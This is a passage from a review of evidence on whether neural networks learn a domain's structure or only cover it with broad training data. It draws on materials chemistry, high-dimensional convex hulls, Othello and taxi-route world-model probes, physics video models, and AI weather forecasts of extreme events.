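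Li and colleagues then mapped the models' representations of the materials in two dimensions and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When magnesium was withheld from training, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in well-covered regions. When oxygen was withheld, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside such regions. R² was close to zero for those compounds and above 0.9 for the few inside. Earlier researchers had trained a network on materials with up to four elements and presented its success on materials with five or more as an emergent ability. On Li and colleagues' map, 92% of those materials were inside the training region.

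More data helped only with cases the training data covered. As the training set grew, predictions for materials with five or more elements steadily improved. But when the researchers withheld hydrogen compounds and increased the number of other materials from 10,000 to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold. The model was learning more about the chemistry of other elements, which behave differently from hydrogen.

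Training data without any magnesium can cover magnesium compounds because the successful models received descriptions of each element's properties, such as its place in the periodic table and its electronegativity, a measure of how strongly its atoms attract electrons. In these properties, magnesium lies among elements that did appear in training. A language model that read each element's name as an arbitrary symbol did worst in most of the single-element tests, despite scoring well on ordinary tests, and Li and colleagues suspect that it lacked information about the elements' properties. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) also reports that describing elements by physical properties improved predictions for unfamiliar materials, especially when training sets were small.

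The periodic table supplied the model with relations between elements, which could make up for a lack of breadth in the training data. Li and colleagues assembled about 1,200 structures containing only the six metals from chromium to copper. When they withheld one metal at a time, they obtained R² scores between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary test. This small, narrow dataset was enough because the metals are similar and the inputs encoded their similarities.

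### Hardly any test case lies between the training cases

The mathematics of high-dimensional spaces seems to contradict the idea that test cases lie inside the training region. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation strictly, as prediction for a case inside the *convex hull* of the dataset. Any other prediction is extrapolation. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the dataset's points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With one input variable, it is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points.

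A calculation shows how rarely a new case falls inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, each with 1,000 independent inputs, and a new case comes from the same distribution. The chance that its first input lies within the range of the training values is 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. The chance that all 1,000 inputs lie within their ranges is 999/1,001 raised to the 1,000th power, or about 13.5%. A case with even one input out of range is outside the hull, and a case with every input in range will usually be outside too, because the hull fills only part of the box defined by the ranges.

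Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

2^(d/2) / d.

For d = 100, the required number of training examples is about 11 trillion, and an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 inputs. Using a network's internal features instead of pixels does not help much. With 30 features from a trained network, only about 1% of ImageNet's test pictures fell inside the hull of its training pictures. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that all current systems extrapolate, and that since many work very well, extrapolation in this sense is no reason to expect failure.

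Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and flattened them into two dimensions with eight popular techniques. In the resulting pictures, many corners falsely appeared to lie between others. Li and colleagues used a different technique for the same purpose, so their maps cannot show that a material is inside the hull. The maps do separate materials that the models predict well from those they predict badly, although Li and colleagues admit that the match is imperfect. The maps evidently capture some kind of nearness that matters for prediction and that the hull misses.

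Photographs of a pendulum show how both sides can be right. Suppose a network learns to predict a pendulum's period from pictures taken at the moment of release, at every whole number of degrees from 1 to 10. A new picture shows a release at 7.5 degrees. It lies outside the convex hull of the training pictures (the set of their weighted averages), because the thin rod darkens some pixels that are light in every training picture, and no weighted average of light pixels is dark. Averaging the pictures for 7 and 8 degrees gives two faint rods, not one rod halfway between. A picture of a release at 90 degrees also lies outside the hull, so being outside it doesn't distinguish the easy prediction at 7.5 degrees from the hard one at 90.

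Measured by angle, 7.5 degrees lies between 7 and 8, and 90 degrees lies far outside the range. Balestriero and colleagues measure position in the raw inputs or in whatever features a network has, while people who call a test case familiar are usually thinking of the few variables that determine the answer. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds test pictures outside the hull even with only 64 features, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as significant yet limited. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which concerns how far engineers should trust a fitted model, takes up the same argument and suggests that the hull may be too cautious a boundary.

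This weakens the contrast between coverage and knowledge of structure. The training pictures cover 7.5 degrees only if the network has extracted something like the angle from thousands of pixels, and the angle is one of the two variables in the pendulum's world model. Defenders of the broad-data view must therefore grant that networks learn some structure. They can reply that a network can extract the angle without learning the sine rule, and that such a network will still fail at 90 degrees.

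### Reading a score when the training cut is unknown

Researchers still use ImageNet-era tests on models trained on much of the web. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) classifies ImageNet as in-distribution for such models, and sketches and other renditions as out-of-distribution. *AspectCLIP* (2026) credits CLIP with impressive robustness to sketches and cartoons. These labels made sense for networks trained only on ImageNet. For CLIP, a high score on sketches is useful evidence that it can handle sketches, but does not show how it would handle a style missing from its training data.

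An average score can also combine very different results on familiar and new cases. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test that its developers describe as new. All the cases may really be new. Or 92% of them may resemble the training data, with the model getting 85% of those right but only 22.5% of the rest (0.92 × 85 + 0.08 × 22.5 = 80). Only someone who can compare the test with the training data can tell which is true.

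A low score is also ambiguous, because the training data may have lacked such cases or the model may have failed to learn from the ones included. Comparisons between methods are easier to interpret if the methods start from the same trained model. For example, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports gains of 0.7 to 1.7 points over its strongest competitor on four ImageNet variants. Both methods adapt CLIP while it is in use. If they start from the same version of CLIP, overlap with its training data may raise both scores but does not readily explain the difference.

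To find out whether a model has gone beyond its training data, researchers have to control which examples are removed from that data, as both experiments with LAION did by retraining. Outsiders cannot do this when a developer keeps the training data private. Even with the full dataset, researchers have to decide which examples belong to the category they want to remove. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered removing every sketch, they were unsure whether to count tattoos, or small drawings on objects in ordinary photographs.

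## How to tell whether a network has learned a domain's structure

A network may score well on apparently new cases because its training data was broad, so researchers also look for more direct evidence of a world model. Some try to read the domain's state from the network's internal activity, or change that activity to see whether the network uses it. Others test whether the network's behaviour is consistent with the state, or whether the network uses the state when learning a new task.

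Much of this work uses the board game Othello because the true state of the board is always known. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out a disc's colour may require following many moves made after it was placed.

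In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with each square represented by an arbitrary symbol. The input did not specify that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Another network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

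To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network had not seen the withheld sequences of moves, although some of their board positions can also arise from other openings.

### Reading the board off the network

A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues recorded the activity at each layer and trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% with an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on at least 20% even with the trained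 network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because researchers had labelled the discs by colour, while the network represents which discs belong to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. This is better evidence that the network itself represents the board, because a linear probe can do very little computation.

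Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and very similar board features across the models, and consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. These results make it less likely that the original result depended on one model's design.

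A high probe score can mislead if the input already gives away most of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a *floor*, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from the whole input. The useful figure is then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data shifted, it contained less information about one important quantity, but the network extracted about the same share of that information as before. The probe score for the quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score was therefore 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82% after it.

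The same calculation is possible for Othello, using figures from *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026). The paper compares probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common content of each square. A linear probe that saw only the list of moves eliminated 79.2% of the baseline's errors, and one that read the trained network's activity eliminated 97.5%. Since the moves determine the board, a perfect probe would eliminate 100%. Reading the network's activity instead of the move list therefore eliminates (97.5 − 79.2) / (100 − 79.2), or 88%, of the remaining errors. That is still impressive, but the raw score of 97.5% exaggerates how much training contributes.

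### Changing the board inside the network

A network may contain information that it never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation and adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed the same board with one disc switched to the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

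Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the predictions averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by just adding a "mine" or "yours" direction from the linear probe to the activity. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

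The unreachable boards are the most persuasive part of this evidence. No set of training games could include them, so the network must have some general way of getting from a board to its legal moves. The edits do not test the earlier step, from the list of moves to the board, because the researchers supply the altered board.

The network may also have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. They suggest simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of those are legal. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to combine several methods.

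Brodjian and colleagues asked how a game's rules affect what researchers can edit in a network trained on it. They trained identical transformers on standard Othello and three simpler games. In two of the simpler games, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and in two of them, discs never flip. They edited each network with a linear probe and with an *inverse map*, a small network trained to turn a board into the transformer's corresponding internal activity. They scored the edits from −1, when the predicted moves still fit the original board, to +1, when they fit the altered one.

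| Rules | Board read from the moves alone | Board read from the trained network | Edit with linear probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

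A probe can easily read the board in every game, but the edits work less well as the rules get simpler. In the last game, a probe can read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, because the discs always form the same checkerboard and a disc's colour depends only on its square. No training game shows what would be legal if a disc had the other colour, so the data do not determine the right response to the edit, which is a small instance of the logicians' argument.

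A failed edit doesn't prove that a network lacks a representation of the board, though. In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, the inverse map scored +0.86 when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game instead of all points at once. An editable board representation can also serve more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single transformers on mixtures of Othello variants and found a largely shared representation of the board. Probes trained on one variant could edit the board in another.

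### Same place, same routes

A network may behave inconsistently even if a probe can read the domain's state from its internal activity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests that need no access to that activity. The tests apply to domains with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two different states in the simplest description of such a domain, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other.

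A network that has learned the domain should therefore accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states, the continuations it accepts after only one of them should be the ones the domain allows after only that one.

Checking only whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves for hundreds of turns.

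"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" bases its main experiment on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey becomes a sequence that gives a starting point, a destination and a direction for each turn. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The paper trains separate transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

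| Training routes | Current intersection read by a probe | Same state, same continuations | Continuations that distinguish states recognised | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate 6,400 routes, then drew a map of the streets those routes required, using real streets wherever possible. The map still had streets that left an intersection in an impossible direction and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors in using a correct map therefore don't fully explain the network's routes.

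The detour experiment sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With a 50% chance, that network completed none, while the network trained on random walks still completed 97%.

This pattern fits the broad-data view well. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a detour takes a network trained only on shortest paths outside its training data, whereas random walks contain many wrong turns. Variety in the data seems to matter more than quantity. There were more than ten times as many routes with simulated traffic as plain shortest paths, and the network trained on the traffic routes was also larger, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-path network.

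The low score for treating equal states alike partly reflects how strict the test is. A network accepts a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch in any of them counted as a failure. Suppose each continuation has 40 turns and a network makes a mismatched judgement on one turn in 1,000, independently. The chance of no mismatch in 1,200 turns is 0.999^1200, or about 30%, so this network would fail on about 70% of states.

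The scores also depend on the probability threshold. At one in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for treating equal states alike and 0.97 for recognising the continuations that distinguish states. At one in a million, the first score rose to 0.99, but the second fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold. The scores at one in 10,000 suggest a considerably better map than the 0.50 in their main results.

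They then tested the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for treating equal boards alike, and only 5% of its games remained legal when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating equal boards alike and 1.00 for recognising the continuations that distinguish boards, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often its moves were replaced. Li, Nanda and their colleagues had read and edited the board represented inside this second network, so its internal board is consistent with its behaviour.

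### Learning a new task from a few examples

People who understand a domain can use that understanding for tasks they have never practised. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an *inductive bias probe* to test networks for this ability. The researchers train an already trained network a little further on a small new task whose answers depend only on the domain's state, then look at how it extends the task to other inputs. Despite its name, the probe does not read the network's internal activity.

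One of their domains is a line with five positions. At each step in a sequence, a walker moves left, moves right or stays in place, and it cannot go beyond either end. For each task, the researchers label every position 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. They show the network 100 sequences, each with the label of its final position, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this for 100 tasks.

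Two scores assess the network's answers without marking them right or wrong, since several ways of extending the labels may be reasonable. The first measures whether the network *respects* state, meaning that it gives the same answer to sequences that end in the same position. The second measures whether it *distinguishes* state, meaning that it doesn't consistently give the same answer to sequences that end in different positions. Both scores are 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. A network that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly but not distinguish it at all.

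The table compares two groups of networks, one that had first learned to predict moves and one that started the new tasks untrained. An *LSTM* reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step.

| Domain and network | Respects state: untrained | Respects state: trained | Distinguishes state: untrained | Distinguishes state: trained |
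|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Line, transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped the LSTM on the line. On Othello, it barely changed the transformer's first score and lowered the second, even though the trained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks had not acquired a bias towards the true state, and they found the same for a transformer trained on planetary orbits.

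They suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, because two different boards can allow exactly the same ones. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 when the legal moves differed. When they trained networks to output the complete board, some of the predicted boards were wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. In their words, a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves.

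These scores could be misleading. A network could represent every board correctly and still generalize as if similar boards had similar labels, as they do in most real tasks. It would then score badly for distinguishing state, because the test assigns each label by a separate coin toss. This objection applies especially to the Othello test, since all its openings are different orders of the same ten moves, and many of the boards must look alike. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways.

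The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

Another result in the same paper supports the world-model view. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to tell which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, while the one trained from scratch reached 75.4%. The first had evidently learned something about the board from predicting moves that it could use on another task. Among the networks they compared, those that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

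### How much of the board the training required

No network in these studies was tested in all four ways. The Othello network trained on random games passed the three kinds of test run on it. The inductive bias probe found little sign of the board in other networks trained on similar games. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths did well when researchers read off their location, but badly on checks of whether their behaviour was consistent.

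Those who think competence requires a world model can point to the first network, which learned a usable board from lists of moves alone. It also comes close to the standard in the theorems of Richens and his colleagues, since its behaviour reveals the structure of the game. Sceptics can reply that networks trained to predict the next step learn little beyond what that step requires, as the grouping of boards by legal moves suggests. For the broad-data camp, the important contrast is between random and championship games, but this comparison is confounded because there were also far fewer championship games.

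Part of the dispute is about what a network must learn to predict next moves. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which identifies exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence also accepts exactly the legal longer continuations. A perfect predictor must therefore behave as if it tracked the board, but their Connect Four example shows that a nearly perfect one need not.

Even a perfect predictor doesn't have to hold the complete board in its internal activity at every moment. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next moves. An LSTM must still remember which of the three it is in, because two steps to the right reach the end of the line from position 3 but not from position 2. A transformer can recount the moves later. This may explain why the LSTM did better on the line, but it had no such advantage on Othello.

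Brodjian and colleagues describe the requirement using a *causal state*, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. If two histories always lead to the same predictions, a network doesn't need to tell them apart to do its training task. They suggest that in standard Othello, few summaries simpler than the board would work equally well. In the version that always produces the same checkerboard, a network can predict perfectly without representing colour separately from position.

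One test of this idea used a simulated world where two discs move across a plane and the network receives only a strip of pixels. Probes could read the discs' positions from the network, but editing along the probes' directions barely changed the predicted next picture. Editing with the inverse map worked, but apparently by inserting a rough version of the next picture instead of the discs' positions. The network seemed to predict by shifting and refining recent pictures.

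The researchers then changed the training so that the viewpoint varied and the network had to compute its internal state before receiving the next picture's viewpoint. With eight-pixel strips, the score for edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55 with a linear probe and from −0.07 to +0.42 with a more complex one. The improvement disappeared when the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. Both kinds of training used the same simulated world, but the network formed a more usable model of it when the task was harder to do without one.

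## What happens when part of the domain is withheld from training

Probes and edits can show that a network represents its domain, but they rarely show whether the representation still works outside the training data. Researchers can test this directly by withholding part of the domain from training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches and other renditions, but they need to know the right answers for the withheld part. Simulated physics provides these answers, and decades of weather records come close to providing them.

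### Beyond the trained range

Kang and colleagues trained networks to continue short videos of simulated balls. In the simplest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The network receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. The researchers measure the ball's speed in the generated frames. In another task, two balls collide head-on, and in a third, a ball moving sideways falls under gravity.

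The training balls had speeds from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The test outside this range used balls that were slower than 0.8 or faster than 4.5, had unfamiliar sizes, or both. Kang and colleagues trained networks with 22 million to 310 million parameters on sets of 30,000 to 3 million videos. For the constant-speed task, they also trained a network with 456 million parameters.

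Inside the range, more data and larger networks both reduced the error. On the constant-speed task, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million videos. This is nearly perfect, since measuring the speed in the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the same network's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger network steadily reduced it. A network with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the training set grew, and the largest network did no better. The other two tasks showed the same contrast.

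Extra information did not help either. Adding the balls' initial states as numbers to the collision videos slightly raised errors outside the training range, and adding descriptions in words raised them a lot. The researchers also took Stable Video Diffusion, a public model trained on internet videos, and trained it further on the constant-speed task. Its error outside the range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a network trained from scratch. But it was also worse inside the range, so this is a poor test of whether training on varied videos teaches mechanics. Kang and colleagues suspect that internet videos differ too much from their videos of simple shapes.

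Weather forecasting allows a similar test on a real system. Traditional forecasting programs, called numerical models, solve the equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models instead learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Many train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a numerical model.

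In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to 5, and stronger storms have lower central air pressure. They deleted every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on a dataset of the same size that kept all the strong storms.

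They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The control networks and the networks trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, until the real pressure reached 988 hectopascals. After that, their predicted storms almost stopped strengthening, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

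For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the networks trained without strong storms predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one. This is close to failure at the edge of the training range, and it would be dangerous in practice. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because these networks were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

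After the snapshots were deleted, the training data still included plenty of storms from outside the tropics, where pressures often fall below 988 hectopascals. These storms did not help, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water, and their winds peak near the centre, whereas in storms at higher latitudes very low pressure often occurs with light winds. A case can therefore be new even when its pressure lies within the training range.

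An earlier paper, *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024), examined a changed climate instead of a stronger storm. It placed the 2017 storm that struck California's Oroville Dam in a future climate and compared learned models with a numerical one. Two of the learned models lost almost all the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. The comparison treats the numerical model's output as the truth because nobody can observe that storm in a future climate.

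A test with a rainfall generator was more encouraging. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, introduced StormGen, which generates many possible continuations from the start of a storm. They trained it on ten years of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas, excluding the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. In a typical case, 34.4% of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall systematically with storm severity.

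The withheld storms included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen generated 64 continuations from one hour of Harvey's rainfall. They lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record. Tsao and colleagues report that StormGen reproduced the storm's development, its spatial pattern and the extreme rainfall totals in river catchments.

But StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers prompted it to generate an extreme storm, using a description derived from the training data, whereas FourCastNet had to predict whether a storm would strengthen. StormGen also succeeds if some of its continuations resemble the real storm, even if most do not. Because the cut removed extreme combinations of duration and intensity, training storms may have come close to a withheld storm on one of the two measures. The result shows that a learned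 generator can produce useful scenarios beyond its most extreme training storms, but not that it could have forecast Harvey.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, also found that a network can be useful for rare events without getting them right. They trained a network on 100 years of weather simulated by a climate model, then compared the heat waves it produced with those in 50,000 runs of that climate model. The network misjudged how often heat waves of a given strength occur, even those expected about once a decade. A century of training data contains about ten such events, so a failure to extrapolate does not fully explain the error.

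Yet the network was good at recognising which simulated weather was heading towards a heat wave. Lancelin and colleagues used its forecasts to decide which of 400 runs of the climate model to duplicate and which to stop. With this guidance, the climate model gave accurate frequencies for heat waves that occur once in tens of thousands of years. The network had learned something about how extreme heat develops, but could not produce correct frequencies by itself.

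### New to one place, familiar elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, so that such storms were unprecedented there but not elsewhere. These networks did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin than networks trained without strong cyclones from any basin. They predicted that every test storm would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

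The inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in some oceans and still fitted every training case. Its inductive bias seems to have favoured the more useful rule, which treats the two basins alike. That rule worked here because storms in both basins have similar physics, but the storms outside the tropics show that this kind of transfer has limits.

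Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 may be another example. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the largest amount in the region's training data. The researchers who studied these forecasts attribute the success to dynamically similar events elsewhere in the training data. They call this *translocation* and distinguish it from extrapolation to events that are new in every region. Their explanation is plausible, but the ocean-basin experiment is stronger evidence of transfer between regions, because Sun and colleagues controlled which storms each network had seen.

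The same distinction matters in a dispute about record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models worldwide with the main high-resolution numerical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. Their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. The paper concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still describes poor performance on unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation.

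Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute this conclusion. The AI models in that comparison give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C and tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C. That forecast never predicts a new record, although half of such days set one, and it is 2°C too low whenever they do. A test that includes only record-breaking days will therefore find a systematic underestimate, even though the forecast was based on the exact odds. A single run of a numerical model does not average the possibilities, so it can predict 42°C.

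A fairer test uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's numerical ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the numerical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For the two AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%.

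The numerical ensemble missed some records because its forecasts covered too narrow a range. After a standard statistical correction, it missed only 9–16% of them. But the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar advantage for four AI ensembles on heat and cold records, and for heat it grew when records were broken by larger margins. For wind, the advantage shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts.

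These studies are convincing evidence against the claim that AI forecasts generally fail beyond local records. They are consistent with the experiment that withheld cyclones, because a record in these studies is the highest or lowest value for one small area at one time of year. A temperature that breaks the January record in one country may be common in another, or in the same country in April. Neither study removed such temperatures from training, so translocation could explain much of the success.

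The same holds in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, where Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones from years after the models' training data ended. The best of the three, FGN, predicted the storm's path better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. GenCast did so for 68% of the storms it could be scored on from 2021 to 2023, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the network that Sun and colleagues retrained, for 58%.

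FGN and GenCast still tended to predict peak winds that were too weak, even though strong storms had not been withheld from their training. Some of this bias may come from ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. The newer models' better tracks are also compatible with the earlier failure, because Sun and colleagues found that removing strong storms from training hardly affected predicted tracks, which depend largely on surrounding winds that are not rare. Their networks could not predict intensity, which remains a weakness of the newer models.

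### Gaps inside the range

Training data can also omit a range of values in the middle. Kang and colleagues trained networks on videos of slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast ones, from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first three frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball's speed drifted towards one of the two training ranges. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the networks began to give correct speeds for most of the missing values. Putting back part of the missing range also helped, even though they kept the total at 200,000 videos.

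For collisions, the researchers removed square blocks from the grid of possible speeds for the two balls. When training cases surrounded the missing block, the error there was nearly as small as on ordinary test cases. The error was large for pairs of speeds outside the region that the training cases enclosed.

Success inside such a gap does not require the laws of mechanics. If balls with masses m₁ and m₂ move along a line at velocities v₁ and v₂ and collide without losing energy, the first ball's new velocity is

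v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

For fixed masses, this is a weighted sum of the two starting velocities. Plotted against those velocities, it forms a flat plane, so a network can fill a hole in the training data by averaging the results around it. A network that had learned the formula could also easily extend the plane beyond the training range, but the networks failed to do so. We would expect both results from a learner that blends nearby cases.

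GPT-2 failed on the block of additions that Hu and colleagues withheld, which shows that having training cases on all sides of a gap is not always enough. The difference from the moving-ball case may be in how similar neighbouring cases are to the network. A ball moving at 2.4 looks much like one moving at 2.5, and a slightly wrong speed is only a slight error. GPT-2 receives number symbols whose order it has to learn, and 99 is simply a wrong answer when the sum is 100. A gap that looks small to the experimenter may therefore not be small for the network.

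### New combinations of familiar parts

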